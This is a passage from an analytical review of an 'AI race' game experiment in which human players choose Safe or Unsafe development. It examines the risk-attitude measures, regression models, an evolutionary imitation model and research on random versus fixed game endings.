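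The gamble choices are another sign that the groups differed from the start. Everyone chose a gamble before reading the rules of the race, so the risk ceiling can't have influenced that choice. Yet the most common choice was the guaranteed payment in the 10% treatment and the third-safest gamble in the other two. Chance may explain part of this. The 10% treatment also lost 34% of its recruits, compared with 19% at the 60% ceiling and 29% at 90%.

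The preregistered comparison has the same weakness, because the 60% and 90% treatments were also run at different times. If people recruited in the autumn were more inclined to choose Unsafe than those recruited in the summer, that difference could have hidden a real deterrent effect of the higher ceiling. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, since it reflects only chance variation between participants.

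### Are people who take risks elsewhere more Unsafe in the race?

The gamble task that Fernández Domingos and Han used to measure risk attitudes follows a method developed by the economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman. Each of its six gambles had two equally likely results:

| Gamble | Lower result (ECU) | Higher result (ECU) | Average (ECU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
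| 2 | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | 52 | 34 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 36 |
| 5 | 2 | 70 | 36 |

From gamble 0 to gamble 4, each step raises both the average payoff and the spread of payoffs. Gamble 5 adds risk without raising the average, so it appeals to people who enjoy risk. If the race were a gamble of the same kind, people who chose riskier gambles should also have chosen Unsafe more often.

Players who chose riskier gambles did not play Unsafe more often. In the preregistered regression, each step towards a riskier gamble goes with about 1 percentage point less Unsafe play, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). The predicted stronger link at higher ceilings didn't appear either (*p* = 0.17). Pham and colleagues analysed the same data and found a correlation of −0.015 between gamble choice and the share of Unsafe choices. Average Unsafe play for the six gambles ranged from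 49% to 62%, with no overall upward trend. Pham and colleagues describe their analysis as independently reproducing the original finding, but both of the original researchers are also co-authors of the new paper and the participants are the same, so it confirms the calculation without adding new evidence about people.

A single choice between gambles is a poor measure of someone's attitude to risk, which makes it harder to find a connection with anything else. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from more than 579,000 people. The estimated reliability of a measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged 0.25 for tasks in which people make risky choices and 0.61 for questionnaires that ask people how willing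 they are to take risks. Different measures also agreed poorly with each other, so it isn't clear that they capture the same trait.

*Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* (2018) discusses an earlier set of studies, with about 1,500 participants, that had similar results. People's answers to questionnaires were more closely related to how often they took risks in real life than their choices in laboratory tasks were.

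Random error in a measure weakens its correlations. With a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation is at most half the true one. Given the number of participants, the correlation Pham and colleagues found has a margin of error of about ±0.1. If their gamble task is as unreliable as Bagaïni and colleagues found such tasks to be on average, the true correlation between risk attitudes and Unsafe play could be as large as roughly ±0.2. A strong connection is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a modest one.

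Pham and colleagues did find one sign of a connection. They grouped players by similar sequences of choices and positions over the first five rounds, and average gamble choices differed between these groups more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.001). Risk attitudes might thus affect when people choose Unsafe without affecting how often. This result is also exploratory, and the analysis left out players whose sequences didn't fit any group.

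Even a perfect measure of risk attitudes might not predict Unsafe play, because Safe isn't always the cautious choice in this game. The outcome of a gamble depends only on chance, but the outcome of the race also depends on what the rival does. Someone who always chooses Safe has no risk of a setback, but loses the entire prize if the rival gets half a step ahead. One early Unsafe choice protects against that and adds only a small risk of a setback. A person who dislikes risk could reasonably make that choice, while a more daring person might choose Safe and trust the rival to do the same.

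## Do players take more risks because a rival does, or because they are behind?

Players in the AI race game were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. There is much weaker evidence that being behind led them to choose Unsafe, although that is the claim in the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper. Both findings are exploratory. After the preregistered predictions about the risk ceiling and risk attitudes failed, the researchers looked at how each choice depended on what had already happened in the race.

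### The exploratory regression

Fernández Domingos and Han mainly use a logistic regression, which relates the chance of an event, here a player choosing Unsafe, to several factors at once. They apply it to the 2,888 choices in the main analysis, using four facts about the race so far: the player's previous choice, the rival's previous choice, the number of steps between them, and the player's choice in round 1. The regression also adjusts for the risk ceiling, gamble choices and demographic differences, and its margins of error allow for the influence that two players in a race have on each other.

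A logistic regression expresses its results in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. Raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. The coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice is 0.607, and *e* to the power of 0.607 is 1.83, so a player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe now has a 65% chance. In the fullest of the six versions that Fernández Domingos and Han published, the results are:

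| | Coefficient | Factor for the odds of Unsafe | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 1.83 | 1.26 to 2.67 | 0.002 |
| Player chose Unsafe in round 1 | 0.217 | 1.24 | 0.99 to 1.56 | 0.06 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the previous round | −0.193 | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.20 | 0.31 |
| Each step the player is ahead | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.56 to just under 1 | 0.048 |

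The rival's previous choice has the clearest effect. Players who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later, but the evidence for this is borderline once the regression includes the rest of the history. The effect of being behind only just passes the usual 5% threshold, without correction for the number of coefficients and versions the researchers examined. It is also small, since a player would have to be about two steps behind for position to matter as much as a single Unsafe choice by the rival. A player falls that far behind only when the rival has chosen Unsafe four more times than the player has.

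A rival who chooses Unsafe instead of Safe also gains half a step, so the player may be responding to the rival's choice, the change in position, or both. The regression gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. Suppose two players are level after both chose Safe. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, the player's log odds of choosing Unsafe next would be about 0.65 higher. The lost half step accounts for between 0.04 and 0.15 of this, depending on which of the regression's position effects is used, and the rest is associated with the rival's choice itself.

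Pham and colleagues fitted the same regression to the same data and got coefficients that differed by at most 0.002, so the calculation is sound. But the history of the race predicts individual choices poorly. They also trained a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, on five facts known before each choice. Given one Unsafe and one Safe choice at random, it rated the Unsafe one as more likely to be Unsafe 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rival's previous choice accounted for 48% of the five facts' total importance in these predictions, and the gap between the players accounted for 14%.

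### When being ahead goes with more Unsafe play

The figure of −0.296 applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. The regression includes interaction terms, which let the effect of position vary with the previous round. Adding the relevant terms gives the position effect for each of the four possible histories:

| Previous round | Effect of each step ahead | Factor for the odds of Unsafe |
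|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.296 + 0.218 = −0.078 | 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170 | 1.19 |
| Both chose Unsafe | −0.296 + 0.466 + 0.218 − 0.183 = 0.205 | 1.23 |

Players who have just chosen Unsafe tend to choose it again more often when they are further ahead. The reversal between the first and third rows has stronger statistical support (*p* = 0.011) than the negative effect that gave the paper its title, though Fernández Domingos and Han don't report whether the two positive effects differ reliably from zero. If the player chose Safe and the rival chose Unsafe, position hardly matters, even though that player has just lost ground and ought to have a strong fear of falling behind.

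The negative effect also applies to a minority of choices. Participants chose Safe about 42% of the time, so both players chose Safe in at most about 42% of rounds, or about 18% if they chose independently of each other.

Two of the published versions include position but no interactions, so they estimate a single effect for the whole race. In one, each step ahead multiplies the odds of Unsafe by 1.11 (*p* is about 0.06). In the other, which adds the player's first move, the factor is 1.07 and could easily be due to chance. Both estimates have players choosing Unsafe more often when ahead, the opposite of the title. With the interactions but without the first move, the effect after mutual Safe play is −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han describe their graph of the raw choices as showing more Unsafe play among players who are behind, but given these results,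 the graph doesn't settle whether being behind makes players take more risks.

A player's position is hard to interpret because it depends on both players' earlier choices. Each Unsafe choice gains half a step over a Safe one, so the gap between two players is half the difference in how often they have chosen Unsafe. A player who is a full step ahead has chosen Unsafe two more times than the rival. That player may simply prefer Unsafe and will probably choose it again. Pham and colleagues point out this problem in their analysis of races between AI models, but it applies equally to people. It also explains why human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, because nobody can win this race without choosing Unsafe more often than the rival.

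Players who habitually take risks are more likely to be in front, so habit can hide a real tendency to take more risks when behind. Controlling for the first move removes some of this bias, but a single choice is a crude measure of habit. Habit can also bias the estimated effect of the rival's behaviour. When two players are level, they have made the same number of Unsafe choices, so a player whose rival has taken many risks has taken just as many. In a regression that holds the gap fixed, some of the apparent response to the rival could therefore be the player's own habit.

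### The preregistered model gives a different picture

Fernández Domingos and Han planned the preregistered regression to test risk attitudes. It is a mixed-effects model that gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. They registered no predictions about rivals or position, so its results on those are also exploratory. However, they chose the form of the model before seeing the data, which gives these results one advantage over those of the other regressions.

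In this model, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice falls from 0.607 to 0.282. The new coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.33 and is not quite significant (*p* = 0.057). The player's own previous choice becomes the strongest predictor (−0.620, *p* < 0.001). If the rival chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe in one round has nearly half the odds of choosing it again in the next. The coefficient for being ahead after mutual Safe play is almost the same as before, at −0.286, but isn't significant (*p* = 0.064). For the other three combinations of previous choices, the position effects are positive, from 0.06 to 0.30.

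Fernández Domingos and Han write that the player's own previous choice is the most robust predictor in both analyses, followed by the rival's. But according to their tables and the paper's main text, the player's own previous choice has no significant effect in the exploratory regression.

The following comparison is for two players who are level. It shows the odds of Unsafe relative to a round after both chose Safe, and the approximate chance of Unsafe in an average pair according to the preregistered model:

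| Previous round | Relative odds, exploratory regression | Relative odds, preregistered model | Chance of Unsafe, preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 1.83 | 1.33 | 69% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.82 | 0.54 | 47% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 2.26 | 0.97 | 61% |

In the preregistered model, players are most likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which they chose Safe and their rival chose Unsafe, and least likely after the reverse. They are about as likely to choose Unsafe after both players chose Unsafe as after both chose Safe. In the exploratory regression, however, Unsafe play is most likely after both players chose Unsafe, which might suggest that mutual risk-taking reinforces itself.

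The evidence for the rival's influence is stronger than the *p*-value of 0.057 suggests, because that figure only covers rounds after the player chose Safe. After the player chose Unsafe, the odds of the player choosing Unsafe again are 1.80 times as high in the preregistered model if the rival also chose Unsafe, and 2.74 times as high in the exploratory regression. In both models, a rival's Unsafe choice is associated with more Unsafe play whichever option the player had chosen.

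The two models give different results because only the preregistered model has a separate term for differences between pairs. Some pairs chose Unsafe much more often than others. A pair one standard deviation above the average has 2.2 times the average pair's odds of choosing Unsafe. In the exploratory regression, when both members of a reckless pair keep choosing Unsafe, each appears to be responding to the other. The preregistered model attributes this pattern to the pair, so the estimated effect of the rival's latest choice is smaller.

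Whether that is an improvement depends on why some pairs were more reckless. The computer matched players at random from those waiting at the time, but people who log in at the same hour may resemble each other, for instance because they live in the same country. The exploratory regression adjusts for the two largest nationalities, while the preregistered model doesn't adjust for nationality. If the players were similar from the start, 1.83 is too high. The race itself could also make a pair more reckless, if an early Unsafe choice provokes a response and both players then stay Unsafe. The pair's high general level would then result from the players' influence on each other, so the preregistered model would remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure, and 1.33 would be too low.

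### Fear, retaliation or self-interest?

Fernández Domingos and Han refer to "fear", which is a motive, but the race recorded only choices. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to explain in their own words why they had chosen Safe or Unsafe, whether the opponent's choices had affected theirs, and which option they had expected the opponent to choose more often. The paper doesn't report the answers, and the researchers exclude them from the public data. The answers would be the most direct evidence available about motives, although people don't always explain their own behaviour accurately.

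If players feared falling behind, those who were behind should have chosen Unsafe more often, regardless of what happened in the previous round. The regressions show this clearly only after rounds in which both players chose Safe. Pham and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their overall pattern of play, and only 5.6% fell into the group they call "reciprocal catch-up". The groups overlap considerably, so the exact share is not very informative, but catching up was not the typical pattern.

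Retaliation explains the response to a rival's Unsafe choice more directly. Fernández Domingos and Han compare it to the tit-for-tat play common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. Retaliation could also account for the position effect. If a player is behind after a round in which both chose Safe, their rival chose Unsafe more often earlier in the race. If players remember those earlier rounds and want to get even, they will choose Unsafe in the same cases as players who are afraid of losing. Because the gap depends only on past Unsafe choices, these data can't separate a desire to get even from a desire to catch up.

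Players may also have been trying to earn the most money. A player who finishes behind bears no risk of a setback, so someone who expects to lose has good reason to choose Unsafe even without fear. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, choosing Unsafe in nearly every round earns the most at every ceiling in the experiment, so self-interest can also explain the response to the rival. It also fits the most striking result of the preregistered model, because a player who chose Unsafe while the rival chose Safe has gained half a step and can protect the lead by returning to Safe, which lowers the risk of a setback. The screen showed players their current risk in every round, so some may have alternated between Safe and Unsafe just to keep it down.

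Of the three explanations, only the one based on money predicts that the position effect should be weak at the 10% ceiling and grow as the ceiling rises. For a player who is sure of winning, another Unsafe choice barely lowers expected earnings at 10% but lowers them a good deal at 60% and 90%. The published regressions can't test this prediction because they assume that the effect is the same in all three treatments, but anyone could test it with the public data. Players chose Unsafe about equally often at the 60% and 90% ceilings, which suggests that most of them didn't calculate very closely.

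Players may also have learned from results, switching to Unsafe because it had paid better. After choosing Safe against an Unsafe rival, a player saw a screen with 0.6 ECU for themselves and 2.4 for the rival. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks* describes a similar ambiguity in prisoner's dilemma experiments. About 75% of players' choices matched the previous action of their most successful neighbour, but the selfish option was nearly always the most successful, so anyone who preferred it for any reason would appear to be imitating.

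*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* proposes that people in such games learn from their own payoffs rather than copying others, repeating choices that turned out better than they had hoped and changing those that turned out worse. In the race game, this would explain a switch to Unsafe after earning only 0.6 ECU. But it would also lead players to repeat an Unsafe choice that had just earned them 2.4 ECU, the most a player can earn in one round excluding the prize. In both regressions, players were least likely to choose Unsafe after such a round. Simple learning from payoffs is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though a player who cares more about the prize than about income from each round might learn differently.

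### How the evolutionary model works

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a theoretical model to explain why responding to a rival could succeed in this game. Its four strategies are Always Safe, Always Unsafe and the two that copy the rival's previous choice. Earlier models often left out copying after an Unsafe opening. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, for example, developers are either always safe or always unsafe, so they cannot respond to a rival during a race.

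The researchers first worked out what each strategy earns on average against each of the others. A short formula gives the answer for two players who never change their choice. If at least one player copies the other, the result depends on how long the race lasts and who is ahead when it ends, so the researchers simulated 10,000 races for each combination.

Next, they place the strategies in a population of 100 simulated players. How well a strategy does depends on which others are common. For instance, opening with Unsafe and then copying does very well among players who are always Safe, but badly among players who also open with Unsafe and then copy when the ceiling is high.

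The population changes by imitation. A player who uses strategy B compares its average earnings, *f*<sub>B</sub>, with those of a player who uses strategy A, *f*<sub>A</sub>, and switches to A with this probability:

probability of switching = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−β(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The selection strength, β, sets how much earnings affect which strategies players copy. At β = 0, the probability of copying is always 50%, whatever the strategy earns. At β = 2, players have an 88% chance of copying a strategy that earns 1 ECU (2 pence) more, and they practically always copy one that earns 10 ECU more. At β = 0.01, an advantage of 1 ECU raises the probability only from 50% to 50.2%, and an advantage of 50 ECU (£1) raises it to 62%.

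Players also sometimes switch to a random strategy. This is called mutation, a term from biology, and it can stand for experiments, mistakes or new people joining. Without it, a strategy that died out could never return, and everyone would eventually be stuck using the same one.

There are 176,851 ways to divide 100 players among four strategies, and the imitation and mutation rules determine how likely the population is to move from one division to another. The researchers use these probabilities to calculate how much of the time the population spends in each division in the long run, and thus the average share of Unsafe choices. Some related models avoid most of this calculation. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), for example, assumes that mutations are so rare that the population never contains more than two strategies at once.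 That assumption wouldn't suit an experiment in which people behaved in many different ways.

### Why the noisy version fits better

Fernández Domingos and Han's reference version uses strong selection (β = 2) and a mutation rate of 2%. Its predictions, as Pham and colleagues report them, are far from what people did:

| | 10% ceiling | 60% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of Unsafe choices, reference version | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
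| Strategies chosen without regard to earnings | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Participants' average from round 2 | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

The reference version is wrong by an average of 44 percentage points. The middle row shows a much simpler alternative, in which earnings don't affect which strategies people use. The four strategies form two pairs, and swapping Safe and Unsafe turns each strategy into the other one in its pair. If all four are equally common, players therefore choose Unsafe exactly half the time, whatever the ceiling. This prediction is wrong by an average of only 9 points.

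The researchers get a better fit by raising the mutation rate to 5% and lowering β to 0.01. They compare this version with the median participant in each treatment, rather than the average, and report that it reproduces the main pattern, with a small difference between the two higher ceilings and a larger one between those and the lowest. But almost any model of this kind will fit the data better with more noise, because noise pulls its predictions towards 50% and the participants weren't far from 50%. Beyond this effect of noise, the model predicts the direction of the remaining differences, but only three treatments test that prediction.

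Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit*, argue that when a theory with adjustable parameters closely fits the data, the fit is little evidence for it unless readers also know which results the theory couldn't have fitted, how precise the data are, and whether other plausible results would have contradicted it. By these standards, the evolutionary model's fit is weak support. Depending on its settings, the model can predict anything from about 50% to 99% Unsafe play at the two lower ceilings, and either near-total caution or an even split at the highest. The experimental averages also have margins of error of several points.

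Independent measurements suggest that people imitate noisily. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), 400 German students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. Each played against four neighbours whose choices and earnings they could see. Fitting the same imitation formula gave a β of about 1.2 with earnings in euros, so a player whose neighbour earned one euro more would switch to that neighbour's choice about 77% of the time. For an advantage of one pound in the race game, the figure is 62% in the noisy version and virtually 100% in the reference version. The noisy version is closer to how the students behaved, although the two games differ too much for an exact comparison.

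Random behaviour was even more common than in the noisy version. When a student and all four neighbours had made the same choice, leaving nobody to imitate, the student still switched about 25% to 28% of the time. Traulsen and colleagues treat these switches as the equivalent of mutations and note that the rate is much higher than is usual in theoretical models. With that much random switching, the race model's results would depend even less on the differences in earnings that are supposed to explain them.

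A noise level that fits one experiment may not fit another. In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) built an evolutionary model of the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing sum or let it grow further. They fitted the level of error in the simulated players' reasoning to two sets of experimental data on the same game and got 0.19 for one and 0.06 for the other. Reasoning error is a different kind of noise from mutation, but the threefold difference is a reason not to treat the best-fitting values in the race game as fixed properties of people.

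The process in the model also differs from what happened in the experiment. Simulated players switch strategies over many generations, after comparing their earnings with those of others in a population. Participants played one race against one rival and never saw how anyone else had done. The model might describe how competitive habits spread through an industry over years, or how people acquired the habits they brought to the experiment, but it doesn't describe how they made decisions during a 20-minute session.

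A stricter test would keep β and the mutation rate at their fitted values and predict the result of a new treatment, such as a 30% ceiling, before anyone plays it. The researchers could also estimate which strategy each participant used, as they planned in their preregistration for an exploratory question, and compare the mix of strategies with the one the model predicts. This would help because two models can predict the same average share of Unsafe choices but differ widely in who makes them and when.

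### Is the paper's title justified?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* claims more than the results support. The evolutionary model can't support the claim about falling behind, because none of its four strategies depends on race position. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the two copying strategies as rough stand-ins for players who respond to the gap, and say that the one that opens with Unsafe puts more weight on catching up. But as they define it, that strategy only copies the rival's last move, so if the rival chooses Safe, it chooses Safe next, however far behind it is.

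The word "drives" is also a problem because it implies causation. The researchers say in their limitations section that their estimates shouldn't be read as the causal effect of one round's action on the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. They are less careful in their discussion, where they recommend policies on the basis that unsafe behaviour spreads by provoking defensive responses.

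The paper's title is easier to defend if "falling behind" means having just been overtaken or outpaced, rather than being behind in total. In the preregistered model, Unsafe play was most common when the player had chosen Safe and the rival had just gained half a step. But a player in that position has also been treated unfairly, in a sense, and has seen that Unsafe brings a better result, and either could also explain the choice.

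A new experiment could separate these explanations. Experimenters could randomly give one player in each pair a head start, so that being behind no longer depended on either player's choices. If those who started behind chose Unsafe more often before seeing any of their rival's moves, retaliation couldn't be the reason. To isolate the response to a rival, participants could play against a computer that follows a fixed sequence of choices, with an early Unsafe choice for some participants and an early Safe one for others. Both sequences could include the same number of Unsafe choices by a later round, so that only the order differed.

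## What changes when nobody knows when the race will end?

A player who falls behind in the AI race game doesn't know how many rounds are left for catching up. Since each round from the fifth onwards has a 20% chance of being the last, a race has a 20% chance of lasting exactly five rounds and a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance of lasting exactly six. Each further round multiplies the probability by 0.8 again:

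| Length of the race | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 20% |
| 6 rounds | 16% |
| 7 rounds | 12.8% |
| 8 rounds | 10.2% |
| 9 rounds | 8.2% |
| 10 rounds or more | 32.8% |

Five rounds is the most likely length, but the mean is nine because some races go on much longer. About one in nine lasts at least 15 rounds. Whenever a player finishes a round from the fifth onwards, the expected number of further rounds is four, however long the race has already lasted.

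The preregistration contained the same wrong mean of ten as the instructions. Adding 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 to the five guaranteed rounds gives ten, which is one round too many because the first draw comes after round 5, not round 6. Fernández Domingos and Han noticed the mistake only when they analysed the data. They consider it too small to matter, and the 173 races lasted 9.56 rounds on average. All participants read the same wrong number, so it can't explain any difference between treatments.

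All three treatments in the AI race experiment used the same stopping rule, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an uncertain ending. The evidence on that effect comes from other games.

### Why a known last round matters in theory

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players can reason backwards from the end. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so each player does better by defecting (choosing the selfish option) in that round. If both are going to defect in the last round anyway, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter defection in the second-to-last round either, and the same argument applies all the way back to round 1.

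With a random ending, there is always a chance of another round in which to retaliate. Suppose two players each earn 65 points when both cooperate and 35 when both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 100. If each player responds to a defection by never cooperating again, defecting gains 35 points now and loses 30 points in every later round. If each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating then earns at least as much as defecting if 30 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 35, which requires δ to be at least 54%.

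In the race game δ is 80% from round 5 onwards, but the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and most of the money comes from a prize paid only at the end. Backward reasoning still works for the last rounds. If both players know that a race with a 90% risk ceiling will last nine rounds, and both choose Safe for the first eight, choosing Unsafe in round 9 raises a player's expected earnings by at least 40 ECU, whatever the rival does. Players who foresee this also do better by choosing Unsafe in round 8. The argument weakens for earlier rounds at this ceiling because each additional Unsafe round adds to the risk.

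An uncertain ending can make an early attack less attractive. A player who opens with Unsafe against a rival using Conditionally Safe, and then copies the rival, is ahead only after odd rounds. At the 60% ceiling, this attack earns an expected 76.3 ECU if the race lasts nine rounds but 45.5 if it lasts ten. Under the actual stopping rule, the race ends on an odd round 56% of the time, so on average the attack earns barely more than staying Safe.

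But the same uncertainty makes it costly to be behind. From round 5 onwards, a player who is half a step behind has a 20% chance of losing the race at the end of the current round. Losing means missing at least half the prize compared with being level, an average loss of 10 ECU per round before allowing for setbacks. In a race with a known ending, a player whose rival has gone back to Safe could postpone catching up until the last round. With a random ending, the race might end before a player who waits has caught up.

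The rule also makes round 5 different from the rounds before it. The rival always has time to respond to an Unsafe choice in the first four rounds, but an Unsafe choice in round 5 may decide the race. If players think this way, Unsafe play should jump in round 5. The public data could show whether it did, although players in round 5 also have a history with their rival, which they don't have in round 1.

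### Prisoner's dilemmas with fixed and random endings

The clearest evidence that people behave differently when they know the last round comes from Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). In this experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in public after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds in advance. Dal Bó matched the two by expected length, so a game with a 75% chance of continuing, which lasts four rounds on average, had a counterpart with exactly four rounds. Participants played up to ten games of each kind, always against a new partner. From the fourth game onwards, they cooperated this often:

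| Round | Random ending, 75% chance of continuing | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 10.6% |

In round 4, players with a fixed ending cooperated about as rarely as people who met only once. The 12-point gap in round 1 is better evidence of what uncertainty does, because at that stage both groups expected the same number of rounds. Misjudging the length is unlikely to explain the gap, since 93% of people gave the correct number or a lower one when Dal Bó asked them in an additional experiment to estimate how long a game with a random ending would last.

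Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs to test whether players respond to the threat of retaliation itself. With a 50% chance of another round, the payoffs in the example above are too tempting for cooperation to last, because it would take a 54% chance to sustain it. The other set needs only a 45% chance. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with that set, compared with 3% with the first.

Normann and Wallace found no such clear effect in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (2004; journal version 2012). Their game resembles the AI race game more closely in its timing, because each participant played only one long game with the same partner and the random draws began after a guaranteed number of rounds. They divided 80 students into four groups of ten pairs each. They told one group that there would be exactly 22 rounds and another only that there would be at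 least 22. For the third group, the game continued after round 22 with a probability of one in six, and for the fourth, with a probability of five in six.

Over the first 22 rounds, the students cooperated 42% of the time with the known ending, 51% with the unexplained one, and 60% and 61% with the two random ones. None of these differences is statistically significant. But with only ten pairs per treatment, and some pairs cooperating in every round while others almost never did, even a real difference of 18 points could easily fail to reach significance. The similarity of the two random endings is harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts lasting cooperation only when the chance of continuing is five in six. Normann and Wallace did find a significant drop in cooperation over the last three rounds when students knew the ending, and no comparable drop in the other treatments.

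Experience may explain part of the disagreement. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. They estimated that raising the chance of continuing from 10.5% to 89.5% would increase first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, from 30% to 69% by their seventh, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. These estimates don't compare fixed and random endings, but they suggest that people learn to take the future into account by playing. Participants in the AI race game played only once, so the threat of future retaliation may have influenced them much less than it did Dal Bó's students.

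### Group games with an uncertain end

A newer test also had participants play only one game. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, put 180 students into groups of four and gave each student five tokens per round. Students could keep a token for $1 or contribute it, which paid every member of the group 50 cents, so the group gained but the contributor lost. Some groups knew they would play six rounds and others knew they would play 11. In a third treatment, a die roll after each round gave the game a one-in-six chance of ending, which gives an average of six rounds.

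In the first three rounds, students contributed between 2.5 and 2.8 tokens on average, with no significant difference between treatments. Contributions then fell as a known ending approached, to 1.1 tokens in the last round of the six-round game and 0.5 in the last round of the 11-round game. Groups with a random ending were still contributing 2.7 tokens in round 11, although only three of the 15 groups got that far.

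Anderson and colleagues also report higher contributions over the whole game with a random ending (2.7 tokens compared with 2.1). This comparison is less convincing than the round-by-round figures because most groups in the random treatment had finished before round 5. Their averages therefore come mainly from early rounds, when contributions were high in every treatment. According to Anderson and colleagues, two earlier experiments on group contributions found no significant overall difference, but some evidence of higher contributions late in the game with a random ending.

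Contributions in the random treatment fell from 2.7 tokens to 1.8 in round 5. This was partly because of which groups were still playing, but contributions also fell from 2.5 to 2.0 among the five groups that played longest. Anderson and colleagues suggest that students expected about six rounds and tried to take advantage just before the end. If people treat an average length as a forecast, the mistaken "ten rounds" in the race instructions could have led some players to save an Unsafe choice for round 9 or 10, though two-thirds of races ended before round 10.

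One of the race experiment's designers had already studied uncertain timing in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020). Groups of six had to collect 120 units of money. Each person started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group fell short, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. One treatment lasted exactly ten rounds. In the second, the game could end from round 8 onwards with a probability of one in three each round, and in the third from round 6 onwards with a probability of one in five. All three averaged ten rounds. The race game uses the third treatment's rule, but with one fewer guaranteed round.

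People contributed earlier when they didn't know when the game would end. Successful groups reached the target only in round 10 when the ending was fixed, but by round 8 on average in both uncertain treatments. Contributions were also less equal under uncertainty. In successful groups, the proportion of people who gave exactly their fair share of 20 units fell from 44% with a fixed ending to 31% and then 19% as uncertainty increased. More people gave less than their fair share, and others made up the difference.

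Contributing earlier didn't make groups more successful. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that 8 of 12 groups reached the target with a fixed ending, 9 of 14 with low uncertainty and 7 of 15 with high uncertainty. With only 41 groups, these differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.50). In the uncertain treatments, members of successful groups tended to give more after the others had given more, and the researchers conclude that this reciprocity helped groups succeed. However, they didn't assign anyone to reciprocate, so people may also have kept giving because the target was coming within reach.

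### Which way would uncertainty push an AI race?

The most consistent finding in these experiments is that people who know which round is the last cooperate less as it approaches, and that a random ending largely prevents this. By analogy, players in an AI race with a known finish should choose Unsafe much more often in the final rounds, and hiding the finish should reduce this increase.

The effect earlier in the race is less clear. Dal Bó's students cooperated more from the start when the ending was random, but the students in Anderson and colleagues' single game did not. The savings game suggests that uncertainty makes people act sooner, which in that game meant protecting the group. In a race, it could mean taking the lead before the rival does, so the same urgency might produce more Unsafe play. An uncertain finish may therefore affect when players choose Unsafe more than how often they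 choose it. This is an inference from games without a winner's prize. Players also knew the odds in every random ending except the one that Normann and Wallace left unexplained, while developers unsure about AI timelines do not know theirs.

A direct test would need only one change to the race game. Experimenters could draw the length of every race in advance, using the existing stopping rule, and tell a randomly chosen half of the pairs how long their race will last. This is better than comparing the existing rule with a fixed nine-round race, because race length also affects the risk of a setback. At the 60% ceiling, a player who chooses Unsafe once has a 6.7% risk in a nine-round race but an average risk of 7.9% under the random rule, since one choice is a larger share of a short race. Using the same distribution of race lengths for both halves removes this difference.

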